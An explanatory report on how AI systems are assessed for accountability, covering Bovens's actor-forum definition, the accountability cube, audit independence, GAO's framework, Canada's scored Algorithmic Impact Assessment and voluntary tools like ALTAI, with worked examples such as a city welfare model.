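# Assessing the Accountability of AI Systems: Checklists, Self-Assessment, Audits and Certification

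## What is being assessed when an AI system is assessed for accountability?

Assessing an AI system for accountability means examining whether the people and organisations behind it can explain what they did, support the explanation with evidence, and bear the consequences if their explanation is unconvincing. The systems range from programs that rank job applicants to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Some organisations assess themselves with checklists and questionnaires, while others bring in outsiders to audit the system or certify that it, or the company behind it, meets a published standard.

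In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, Miranda Bogen (2025) found that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise. People use "accountability" even more loosely, because everyone is in favour of it.

### An actor and a forum

Most writing on AI takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, who developed it to study whether the European Union had too little accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may question the actor and judge the answers. The actor may then face good or bad consequences. Parliaments, courts, audit offices, superiors and journalists can all be forums. With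 AI, the actor is usually the developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which uses it. The forum may be a regulator, a court, a board, a customer or a person affected by the system.

Suppose a rejected applicant complains to an equality regulator about an employer's screening software. The employer has to tell the regulator how the software scores people and what tests it ran. The regulator's staff ask why the tests left out older applicants, decide whether the answer is good enough, and can order the employer to stop using the software. If the staff lacked either the power to question the employer or the power to stop the software, the employer would be reporting to the regulator without being accountable to it.

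Scholars have disagreed over whether that last power belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone imposes it, separates being held to account from volunteering information. But Bovens prefers the word "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone and still obtain redress, and because bad publicity can end a career without any formal penalty. The consequences need not come from the forum itself. National audit offices, for example, expose waste and usually leave it to parliament to force a change. An AI auditor is often in the same position, and accountability is incomplete if nobody can act on the audit report.

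Transparency and responsibility are easy to confuse with accountability. Transparency is a precondition for accountability, but a company can publish a description of its model without any particular forum having to scrutinise it. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), likewise treats disclosure as valuable mainly because it supports accountability. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) uses "responsibility" for obligations that someone has spelled out in advance. A data scientist may be responsible for checking the training data, for example, and becomes accountable when somebody can ask whether they did so and what they found.

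Liability is legal responsibility, with sanctions for misconduct. Kowald and colleagues treat it as part of accountability, though the two do not always coincide. A company can pay to settle a lawsuit without explaining anything, and a newspaper can get an explanation when nobody has broken the law.

The word "accountable" is also used more loosely, as praise. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A company that calls itself accountable in a statement of principles is claiming the virtue. An outsider can hardly test that claim, because people disagree about what accountable behaviour requires. But an assessor can find out whether a forum exists and what it can do.

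### Why AI makes it hard

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four reasons why nobody is held accountable when computers cause harm. Too many people contribute to the system, programmers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and software firms own their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) revisits these barriers and argues that machine learning strengthens them.

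Different groups often make the many decisions involved in building a model, such as what to predict, which data to collect, what sort of model to train, which trained candidate counts as best and how to monitor it in use. Bovens described this problem of "many hands" in ministries and gave a forum four ways to deal with it: hold to account the whole organisation, its chief, any member for the conduct of all, or each individual for their own contribution. These work best when everyone involved belongs to one organisation, which is often not the case in AI. For example, a large company may train a general-purpose model, which a smaller firm adapts to recruitment and an employer installs. If the resulting system disadvantages some applicants, the large company may have failed to state the model's limits, or the smaller firm may have ignored them. Cooper and colleagues think a forum will struggle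 to establish which without help.

A forum also needs to ask about a fixed version of a system. Developers update models after release, in some cases with every user interaction, so a finding about the March version of a hiring model is weak evidence about the September version. Kowald and colleagues list how to assess the accuracy of systems that change after release as an open research question. Bogen advises auditors to disclose which version they examined. The version is part of an assessment's scope, along with the system, use, risks and period it covers.

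Tracing a bad output to a bad decision is also difficult. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer classifier that, according to its developers' tests, will be right 94% of the time. The developers expect it to be wrong in the other 6% of cases, so when it misses a patient's tumour, they can attribute the error to statistics. If accuracy in the clinic later falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug, when the cause may be negligence or patients who differ from the people in the training data. These excuses are plausible because some of these errors really are nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing harm through reused components as a technical challenge that engineers can address.

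An assessor of an AI system's accountability has to find a person or organisation that can pay a fine or lose a licence, because a model can do neither. Blaming the machine is easier, but Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which causes the injury but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" for the same reason. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) does describe AI itself as the agent that a forum questions and sanctions. But when the paper sets out how the mechanism should work, the forum puts its questions about the AI to "a responsible party", so in practice the two views agree.

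### The accountability cube

Bovens's definition determines whether a relation counts as accountability, but not how much accountability it involves. *The Accountability Cube* (Brandsma and Schillemans, 2013) develops a measure of this from a literature review and applies it to the input of Dutch and Danish civil servants into European decision-making. The cube has three axes: how much information the actor gives the forum, how intensively the two discuss it, and how many opportunities the forum has to impose consequences. A relation strong on all three sits in one corner, and a relation with none of them sits in the opposite corner. The cases in between are the most interesting, because a relation can be high on one axis and near zero on the others.

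In *Accounting for input in comitology committees*, Brandsma used surveys and interviews to study how Dutch and Danish ministries oversee their officials who sit on EU committees. The officials' superiors could generally reward or sanction them but had little basis for doing so, because they did not actively process information about what the officials did in committee and seldom discussed it.

An AI system can be well documented without anyone being accountable for it. Imagine that a city publishes forty pages on the model that picks out welfare claims for investigation, covering its training data, error rates and known weaknesses. A claimant reads that the model wrongly flags people with irregular incomes. But no office has to answer the claimant's questions, the city's auditor has no mandate over software, and the contract lets the supplier carry on regardless. This case would rate near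 the top on information and at the bottom on discussion and consequences. By Bovens's definition, nobody is accountable to the claimant. In a comment that the NTIA cites, Generally Intelligent called disclosure requirements without consequence a possible "decoy". The same problem occurs inside companies, where managers often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations, according to research that Bogen reviews.

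Houston's school district went wrong in another way, by relying on scores it could not explain. As Kun recounts, the district used a proprietary algorithm to score teachers on their pupils' test results, and considered the scores in decisions about dismissal and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software calculated the scores. The teachers eventually won in court, and the district gave up the algorithm about a decade after introducing it.

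Kun thinks discussion is the part of accountability that people working on AI most often leave out. It was largely missing even from the case Kun presents as accountability done well, a 2020 audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for employers. A team of academics asked for material, received it, evaluated it without the company's involvement, asked for more, and announced their results. Brandsma and Schillemans, whom Kun quotes, argue that during discussion a forum may find out what it really cares about, and the actor may learn what the forum wants.

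Kowald and colleagues apply the cube to AI and add that the weight of each axis may vary with the setting. They would rate accountability high where people widely follow a voluntary standard, even without a legal penalty, and lower where people ignore a binding rule. This shifts from measuring a relation to measuring good behaviour. A developer that follows a voluntary standard behaves well but may still owe nobody an explanation, unless, for example, its customers would leave if it stopped following the standard.

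### Behaviour, process and organisation

An assessor can examine how the system behaves, how people built and checked it, or how the organisation around it works. In the pymetrics case, the company tested each model's behaviour against the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a model passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7 and the model fails. The auditors mainly examined the company's process, asking whether it had implemented the test correctly, whether demographic data had entered training, and whether checks would catch a mistake or deliberate tampering. A passing ratio on one day is little evidence that the company would notice a failing one, and a sound process can still produce a bad model.

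Some faults lie instead in the organisation that uses the system. *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability* (2018) describes a set of questions about both an algorithm and the organisation that uses it. In a trial at a financial institution, the questions revealed that nobody had the job of making sure the algorithm worked as planned, which no test of outputs would have shown. One trial, reported by the tool's own designers, is weak evidence that the tool works in general, but a gap like this leaves a forum with no one to question. Assessors who look at the organisation often examine its management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines it uses to control some part of its work.

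### How independent is the assessor?

According to Bogen's summary of research on AI audits, a first party is a company assessing its own products, a second party is a reviewer under contract to that company, and a third party is a reviewer with more independence. In certification, a second party is typically a customer checking a supplier, and a third party is any assessor who belongs neither to the organisation nor to its customers, even if the organisation pays for the assessment. The term "third party" therefore covers more assessors in certification and does not specify how independent they are.

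Bogen grades independence on a scale. The low end consists of people with direct, privileged access to the system, who can assess it thoroughly and early and leave documents for others to check. A credible assessor with reasonably little stake in the result is in the middle, and their verification can give outsiders some confidence that the organisation made a reasonable effort. The high end consists of journalists, academics and advocacy groups who choose their own questions and publish what they find, sometimes without the company's knowledge. An assessor's place on the scale depends on who decides which systems and questions are in scope, who controls publication, and whether the assessor hopes for more work from the same client.

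Two audits of hiring software show how widely audits in the middle of the scale can differ. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, hired the auditing firm ORCAA and required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. The report did not disclose how far the company had influenced the description of the findings. The academics who audited pymetrics published their contract, protocol and budget. The company paid a research grant to their university before they delivered results, and it could keep proprietary information out of the publication but could not edit the findings. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest.

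### What each kind of assessment produces

| Term | What it produces | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Answers to a fixed list of questions or steps | The team, its managers and later reviewers |
| Impact assessment | A structured forecast, before or during use, of whom a system may affect and how | Whoever decides whether to go ahead; sometimes a regulator or the public |
| Audit | Findings from a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria | The client, and any regulator or reader who sees the report |
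| Assurance | A degree of confidence that claims about a system hold | Customers, investors, regulators |
| Certification | A third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard, usually for a fixed period | Buyers and officials who will not examine it themselves |
| Accreditation | A higher body's recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial | Anyone deciding whether to trust that certifier or auditor |

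A criterion is a stated requirement, such as the four-fifths ratio. Evidence, such as a record, test result, interview or observation, supports or refutes the claim that a system or organisation meets a criterion. A self-assessment is any assessment by the organisation responsible for the system, usually with a checklist or questionnaire. Impact assessments are often self-assessments. European law adds conformity assessment, in which a provider shows, with or without an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements.

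Impact assessment fits Bovens's scheme least well because it forecasts, while accountability in the narrow sense concerns past conduct. A forecast becomes useful for accountability when a forum can return to it later and ask why events turned out differently. Assurance is the only term in the table that refers to a quantity, and an audit may provide a lot of it or hardly any. It is easy to read too much into a certificate. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a trade-union body, told the NTIA that certificates generally establish only that a developer followed a promised set of guidelines, often the company's or the industry's own. Accreditation covers only the assessor, so an accredited certifier can still issue a certificate for a narrow and undemanding standard.

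Choosing between such different methods requires common criteria. Two are effectiveness, the degree to which a method finds faults and gets them fixed, and credibility, the degree to which an outsider has good reason to believe the result. A method may do well on only one of these. Employees with full access may find faults that no outsider would, but Bogen notes that organisations left to themselves may pick the tests most likely to make them look good, and that their lawyers may resist writing results down. An outsider without access has less reason to please the organisation but may miss the main risk or misread the results.

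Credibility also differs from being believed. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, whom the NTIA cites, coined "audit-washing" for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's characteristics, performance or risks. Such an audit can persuade a company's customers without giving them a good reason to trust the system.

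## How does a checklist turn responsibility into evidence?

Checklists for AI usually start from a principle, such as fairness or accountability, that is too general to check. Somebody has to turn it into a criterion that a system or organisation can fail, write a question that tests the criterion, and find a record that supports the answer. Each answer also needs someone responsible for it, so that the people holding the organisation to account know whom to question. The checklist should also state what the organisation will do about a bad answer, and by when.

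Suppose the city that used the welfare model and left claimants with no office to complain to now adopts a checklist. One item is that people can contest a decision. The table shows that item going through the checklist twice, with invented figures.

| Step | A bare "yes" | An answer with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The city answers to claimants | The city answers to claimants |
| Criterion | People can contest a decision | If a payment stops after the model flags a claim, an official with the power to restore it reviews the case within 30 days of an appeal |
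| Question | Is there a way to contest decisions? | How many claimants appealed from July to September, how long did they wait, and how many decisions changed? |
| Answer | Yes | 212 appealed, 190 had an answer within 30 days, and officials reversed 61 decisions |
| Supporting record | A web page with an email address | A log with the dates, reviewer, outcome and reasons for each appeal, and the staff rota for the appeals desk |
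| Named owner | "The digital team" | The manager of the appeals desk, by name |
| Remedy | None | Back payment for claimants who win, an extra reviewer for the late cases, and a change to the model if the same error recurs |
| Date | None | Figures to 30 September, extra reviewer by 1 November, next check in January |

A "yes" on a checklist can be true but provide very little evidence of accountability. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, brought together 23 experts to discuss how to audit AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that one expert's organisation takes five years to resolve disputes and another's has a seven-year backlog of appeals, yet both could truthfully say they have a process for handling them. The experts said auditors should ask who handles appeals, what rubric they use and whether the results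 lead to changes in the system. Once a system is in use, auditors should also look at the appeals themselves, how staff processed them and how they ended.

Even good figures need interpretation. In the example, officials reversed 29% of the decisions that claimants appealed, which could mean that the model flags many people wrongly or that the reviewers are unusually willing to overrule it. A rate of zero might reflect excellent decisions or reviewers who uphold every decision. If hardly anyone appeals, perhaps nobody told claimants that they could. An auditor would also want the total number of stopped payments, a copy of the letter sent to claimants, and a sample of case files to read.

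Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, propose writing the whole chain down as an "assurance case", a structured argument that the evidence justifies a claim about a system. They worked at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and wrote the proposal for a Council of Europe committee. A project team first sets its goals and works out which properties the system or project must have to meet them. It then acts to secure those properties and compiles evidence of what it did. This last step is weak because evidence of an action does not by itself establish the action's effect. If the city keeps a job advertisement as evidence that it tried to staff its appeals desk, it still needs the log to establish whether claimants got answers.

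### What makes a question checkable

Someone else can check an answer if they can get the records behind it and would reach the same answer from them. "Did any group's selection rate fall below 80% of the highest group's rate last quarter?" can be checked this way because it specifies the measure, the threshold and the period, whereas "Do you take fairness seriously?" specifies none of them. An honest answer to the first question could also embarrass the organisation, which suggests that the question is a good one.

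GAO's framework consists of 31 practices, each with questions for the organisation and procedures for an auditor. The procedures nearly always involve collecting documents, reviewing them, and interviewing people. To check who is responsible for a system, for example, GAO tells auditors to collect organisation charts and the charters of governance boards, and to assess whether the structure allows timely corrections. Auditors then interview managers and other staff to find out whether people understand who has authority over what. One expert added that auditors should read meeting minutes to check whether the people on the chart actually meet.

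GAO distinguishes testimonial evidence (what people tell the auditor), documentary evidence, and physical evidence (what the auditor inspects directly). The appeals manager's statement that two people work on appeals is testimonial evidence, the staff rota is documentary, and what the auditor sees on a visit to the office is physical. GAO also separates sufficiency, the quantity of evidence, from appropriateness, its relevance, validity and reliability. Two hundred pages of appeals policy are a large quantity of evidence, but they are not appropriate evidence of how long claimants waited.

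A question cannot be checked if the organisation does not keep the data needed to answer it. One expert at GAO's meeting gave the example of an organisation that lists gender discrimination among its concerns but deliberately records nothing about gender. Another said that some organisations avoid collecting such data for fear of exposing themselves to discrimination claims. The fear may be reasonable, but without the data neither the organisation nor outsiders can find out whether its system discriminates.

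Many of GAO's questions begin "To what extent", and two competent auditors could answer them differently. GAO deliberately leaves out exact criteria and acceptable levels of performance, because these depend on what the system is for. Somebody therefore has to set the thresholds before the assessment starts, because an organisation that sets them after seeing the results can choose ones it has already met.

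### Records from design to retirement

An assessor who arrives two years after launch cannot observe the design meetings, and the people who attended will remember them poorly. Records written at the time should identify each important decision, who made it, when and why.

At the design stage, the main record is a risk register, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious each risk is, what the organisation will do about it and who is in charge of that response. The city's register might say that the model could wrongly flag people with irregular incomes, and name the head of benefits as the owner of that risk. GAO advises separating the risks that the AI adds from those that would exist without it, such as fraudulent claims. The file should also state the project's goals specifically enough for an auditor to check later whether the system met them.

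Data documentation should cover where the data came from, who collected them and why, and how the team cleaned and labelled them. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) takes several of its criteria from "datasheets", a standard set of headings for describing a dataset. The documentation should also cover the data that the team discarded, which are easy to forget. A team may drop an item when labellers cannot agree on it, and one of GAO's experts warned that this can introduce bias. For example, a benefits model trained only on cases that labellers agreed on may do badly on the others.

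For training, the file should explain which models the team considered, why it chose this one, and how someone else could reproduce the result. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes decision thresholds in this record. The score at which the city opens an investigation determines how many claimants it will investigate, though it can look like a technical setting. The record should therefore show whether an engineer or the head of benefits chose that score.

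A test report sets out the data, the measures, the results for each group of people, the known limitations and who ran the tests. An auditor should check that the team kept the test data separate from the training data, because an overlap inflates the results. Under GAO's procedures, auditors also run test cases through the model themselves. Reading the source code is less practical because it requires expertise that auditors may lack, and one expert said that such audits can take up to five years.

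The release sign-off is a dated statement in which someone with authority accepts the test results and the remaining risks for a particular version. It means little if that person could not have refused. A participant in GAO's meeting whose organisation had set up an AI ethics board said they had learned the importance of giving the board enough power to make decisions.

After release, the change log should show who made each change, why they made it and who reviewed it. One expert told GAO that a full log can go back a decade, and that without it an auditor will struggle to find what is going wrong. The team should also decide in advance how much drift it will tolerate. Data drift is a change in the inputs compared with the training data, and model drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and predictions. Staff should use an incident log to record failures and their responses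 as they happen. Xia and colleagues want a separate account afterwards, with a timeline, the people responsible and the corrective action.

For an individual appeal, records of ordinary operation are the most useful. Gursoy and Kakadiaris propose that the organisation log inputs, outputs, model files, times and operators. If a claimant appeals in June against a decision made in March, the city needs the claimant's March data and the March version of the model to find out what happened.

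Systems also outlive their usefulness. One of GAO's experts noted that a model trained on traffic patterns in 2019 might have been useless in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced traffic. GAO asks whether the organisation has measures for deciding when to retire a system and a procedure for retiring it. The file should then show who decided to retire the system and who will keep the logs, because with a seven-year backlog some appeals will still be open after the system is gone.

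### Who answers for which decision

Project managers often use a responsibility assignment matrix to show who does what. In the common RACI version, R marks whoever does the work and A ("accountable") the one person who answers for the result. C marks people whose advice the team seeks beforehand, and I those it informs. The city might fill one in like this:

| Task | Head of benefits | Data lead | Legal officer | Appeals manager | Vendor |
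|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use a model | A | R | C | C | I |
| Document the training data | I | A | C | I | R |
| Set the score that triggers an investigation | A | R | C | C | C |
| Approve release | A | R | C | C | I |
| Log changes to the model | I | A | I | I | R |
| Decide appeals | I | C | C | A, R | – |

The A here is narrower than accountability in Bovens's sense. It shows who answers to the city's management, while a court or regulator may still hold the city as a whole to account. But it makes the problem of many hands easier to manage. A row with no A shows a decision that nobody answers for, like the gap found in the trial at a financial institution. If a row has two As, each person can assume that the other is dealing with the decision.

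The matrix records what the organisation intended. An auditor can find out what happened by comparing it with the names on the release sign-off and in the change log. If the head of benefits is listed as accountable for release but an engineer approved the last four versions, the matrix is out of date or people are ignoring it. The auditor should also ask whether the head of benefits has the expertise and time to refuse a release.

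### When the vendor holds the records

The matrix assigns the work on two of the records to the vendor, but the city's data lead is accountable for them. A deployer can log its own inputs, outputs and appeals, but the vendor usually has the training data documentation, the original test results and the model's change history. If the city ticks "yes, the training data are representative" because the sales brochure said so, it is passing on a claim it has not checked. Houston's school district was in a worse position, since it could not explain its teachers' scores at all.

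GAO's experts said vendors may withhold information because outsiders might reverse-engineer the product, or because training data may contain private information such as medical records. GAO says the contract should give the buyer enough access to the data, models and parameters for oversight and auditing. Auditors then check whether the buyer has established that the vendor's information is complete, accurate and valid. Canada's government goes further and keeps a right to access and test automated decision systems, including every released version of proprietary components, when an audit, investigation or court case makes this necessary. This access is subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

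A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it helps to know what other buyers obtained. *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024 but were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. In the underlying GAO review, officials from five agencies said their main difficulties included contract terms, rights over data and intellectual property, and early testing and continuous evaluation. Some agencies are probably each negotiating from scratch for the same records.

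The city's vendor may itself have adapted another company's general-purpose model, in which case it might not have the training records either. The city could still run the product on old cases whose correct outcome it knows, which would produce evidence about how the system behaves but not about how it was built. For questions about how it was built, "we asked on 3 May and the vendor refused" is a better entry than "yes", because a forum can see from it whom to question next.

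### Three ways to organise the questions

Xia and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built their Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue from 40 academic studies and 24 other documents. It contains eleven process metrics, which are things an organisation should do. Five concern responsibility, four auditability and two redress. The catalogue pairs these with resource metrics, such as the laws, guidelines and tools that help with the work, and product metrics, which are the documents or features that should result. For the history of the data, for example, the process is keeping detailed records, the resources include a datasheet, and the product is a provenance record. This pairing helps assessors because they can examine an organisation's conduct by asking for a specific document.

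But the metrics mostly take yes-or-no answers, so the city's web page with an email address might well pass as a reporting channel. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and as of 2023 they had not yet validated the metrics with users. The two redress metrics are incident reporting and built-in redundancy, meaning backups that keep the system running when a part fails. Backups don't help a claimant who is wrongly flagged when all the parts are working.

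Gursoy and Kakadiaris arrange 56 criteria in a four-by-four matrix. The rows are data, model, code and the system as a whole. The columns are development (mostly records of how people built the system), assessment (tests and evaluations), mitigation (ways to prevent or fix problems) and assurance (guarantees about the system and its use). An audit produces a "system card" of four concentric rings, with a coloured arc for each criterion, from red for the worst result to green for the best. This layout makes it easy to see where in a system a problem lies. Fairness, for example, has separate arcs for the data, the model's outputs, corrective techniques and monitoring in use. Green for outputs and red for monitoring would mean that the model treated groups fairly in testing but nobody has monitored it since.

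The matrix covers the organisation in less detail. It has criteria for the training of operators and the diversity of the development team, but none for a governance body or for who has the authority to stop the system. Gursoy and Kakadiaris designed it for models trained on labelled examples and left detailed guidelines for rating each criterion to future work. Some criteria, such as liability insurance for AI, were too new to have a settled measure. Gursoy and Kakadiaris also decline to combine the arcs into a single score, since the right balance depends on the social and legal setting.

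GAO groups its practices under governance (nine), data (eight), performance (nine) and monitoring (five). It pays more attention than the other two to the surrounding organisation and to changes over time, including whether a system that works in one place will work in another. Besides the expert meeting, GAO drew on 34 interviews and 68 publications, and it included a practice if at least two independent sources called it important. This shows that people recommend the practice, but provides little evidence about whether it prevents harm. GAO has since cited the framework in its work on AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

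| Item | Metrics Catalogue | System Cards | GAO framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds which role | A metric of its own | Only through records that trace design decisions to people | A practice of its own, with interviews to check it |
| Source code | Version records | Ten criteria | One of several things an auditor may collect |
| Vendor's records | Procurement roles and written agreements | Licences and ownership | Access clauses and checks on the vendor's information |
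| Retirement | Part of the governance committee's remit | No criterion | Questions about when and how to retire a system |
| Contesting a decision | No metric; incident reporting comes closest | No criterion; feedback, remedies and human oversight each cover part | No practice; appears in the experts' advice on evidence |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that none of the three checklists has a separate item for the right to contest a decision. That right is about as close as a checklist gets to Bovens's idea of a forum that can question an actor. The city could work through all eleven metrics, 56 criteria or 31 practices without having to say how many claimants appealed, so it would have to add that question itself.

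## How do self-assessment tools turn answers into scores and duties?

Once the city has answered its checklist questions, it has to decide what the answers mean. For example, if the welfare model does well in tests but claimants wait months for an appeal, the city must decide whether to launch it, delay it, or ask someone senior to approve it. Several governments have published self-assessment tools that help with this step, and four of them work as follows.

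| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A department's answers, each worth a number of points | A score and an impact level from I to IV | Binding duties that grow with the level |
| The EU expert group's ALTAI | Answers on seven requirements | A chart and recommendations | Nothing binding |
| The UK's AI Management Essentials | Answers about the organisation, with some questions depending on earlier answers | A record of which practices are in place | Nothing binding |
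| Singapore's AI Verify | Answers with supporting documents, plus the model and test data | A report that combines the answers with test results | Nothing binding |

### Canada's scored questionnaire

A Canadian federal department must complete the assessment before it uses software to make, or help make, a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers about 97 institutions. The rule applies even if an official makes the final decision and the software only supplies a score or a summary, and even if the software involves no AI. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its own legislation. Systems from before April 2020 are also exempt, unless a department has significantly modified them since.

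The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or how the department manages that risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
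| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. This score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in level I (up to 25%, little or no impact), level II (26–50%, moderate), level III (51–75%, high) or level IV (76% and above, very high). If the mitigation points reach 80% of their maximum, the raw score falls by 15%; otherwise they have no effect.

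The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the final result. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows that many of the mitigation questions have two versions. At the design stage, for example, the department says whether clients will be able to challenge a decision, and before launch it says whether they can. The first score therefore depends partly on what the department plans to do.

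### A worked score

Suppose that a federal department ran the welfare model and that its answers came to 93 of the 169 risk points. That is 55%, so the model is in level III. The department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, and so qualifies for the deduction. Taking 15% off 55% leaves 46.75%, which is in level II. (If the rule means 15 percentage points, the result is 40%, which is also in level II.)

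With 61 mitigation points, or 79.2%, the department would have received no deduction and the model would have stayed in level III. A single mitigation point can therefore offset about 14 risk points. The deduction can move any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58.8% from level III to level II.

The level determines the duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which Canada amended in June 2025. The table compares levels III and II under the 2023 text and gives the main differences in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal that preceded the amendment.

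| Duty | Level III | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | A human must make it | The system may make it (under the proposal, staff could override it) |
| Approval to operate | The deputy head, who runs the department | None (under the proposal, an assistant deputy minister) |
| Staff training | Documentation and compulsory courses (under the proposal, recurring technical training) | Documentation (under the proposal, general training for each role) |
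| Notice to the public | A notice and a published description of the system | A notice |
| Plans for when the system is unavailable | Required | Not required (the proposal removed this duty at every level) |
| Peer review | At least one expert | At least one expert |

The requirement for a human decision matters most to a claimant. At level III, an official has to decide whether to stop a payment, while at level II the model can decide alone. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat confirms that the current rules still require more human involvement at higher levels. Some duties apply at every level, including consulting lawyers, monitoring results and offering people any available way to challenge a decision.

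### Who checks the answers?

The department itself provides the mitigation answers, and it may well prefer the lighter duties of level II. From level II upwards, an expert reviews the assessment before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the reviewer should begin by checking the answers against the available information to confirm the level. If the assessment needs correcting, the reviewer should pause the review until the department has dealt with the discrepancies.

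This safeguard does not cover level I, so a department that understates its risks enough to be rated level I also avoids the review that might have caught the mistake.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* rated a model used in unemployment insurance at level I. About 300,000 times a year, the department receives new information about a claim that may require it to recalculate someone's benefits. The model predicts whether the recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the cases in the last group. The department reported that the model identifies these cases accurately 90% of the time, and that the worst error would be to predict no change for someone who is owed more money. It still rated the likely effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point.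 The total was 30 points, and under the rules of the time the model needed no peer review, public notice, staff training or special approval.

The department planned random manual checks of cases the model predicted would stay unchanged, and these may catch some errors. But two of its answers conflict. It received four risk points for answering that the model connects to other IT systems, and one mitigation point for answering that the model's information stays in a closed system with no connections to any other. It explained its low rating on rights and freedoms with a paragraph about reducing the backlog, and repeated that paragraph for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. A peer reviewer would probably have questioned both the conflicting answers and the repeated explanation.

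Uncertainty can also lower a score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This rule is strict on mitigation questions, where a department gets little or no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it is lenient on risk questions, since a department that has not found out how long a harm would last scores the same as one that knows the harm would be brief.

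Departments can get help from the Secretariat's staff, but they do not have to. Benoit Deshaies, who helps oversee the tool, said assessments tend to be more robust when departments get this help (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*). IT departments completed many of the early assessments, and Deshaies doubted that technical staff could judge effects on human rights without colleagues from other fields.

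### Three tools that only advise

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, published the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI) in 2020. The list covers human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. An online version turns an organisation's answers into a chart with one axis for each requirement and gives recommendations. ALTAI is voluntary, and a good result does not satisfy the EU's AI Act, which has its own requirements.

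Some of the accountability questions concern auditability. The organisation answers whether it can trace how it built the system, where the training data came from and what the system did, and whether independent third parties could audit it. The rest concern risk management, and cover whether the organisation:

- has planned for outside guidance or audits, and whether the outsiders stay involved after development
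- has trained staff in the risks and the law that applies
- has considered setting up an ethics review board
- keeps checking the system against ALTAI, and records conflicts between the requirements and how it resolved them
- lets suppliers, users, workers and others report risks and biases, and revises its risk management in response
- has built in redress for people whom the system may harm.

A "yes" means much more for some of these questions than for others. An organisation can truthfully say that it considered an ethics board even if it decided against one, or that outsiders could audit its system even if no one ever has. The question about redress fills a gap in the three earlier checklists, but ALTAI sets no time limit for an appeal and requires no figures.

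The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool* assesses an organisation's management system, so a company answers it once for all its AI. Its ten sections cover the record of AI systems, AI policy, fairness, impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias mitigation, data protection, issue reporting, and communication with third parties. Most answers are yes or no, a frequency, or a choice between "all", "some" and "not any". A company with a hundred AI systems would answer "some" if it had covered anywhere from one to ninety-nine of them.

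The tool branches, so an answer can determine which question comes next. A company that keeps no record of its AI systems skips the irrelevant questions about how complete the record is and how often staff update it. But the branching also skips some questions that would still be useful. A company that buys AI from a supplier first answers whether it has records of all the data the supplier used for training. If it has none, it skips the question about whether it checked the data for bias, although it could have asked the supplier for the results of a bias audit. Similarly, only companies with a process for responding to failures have to answer whether they have defined conditions for shutting a system down.

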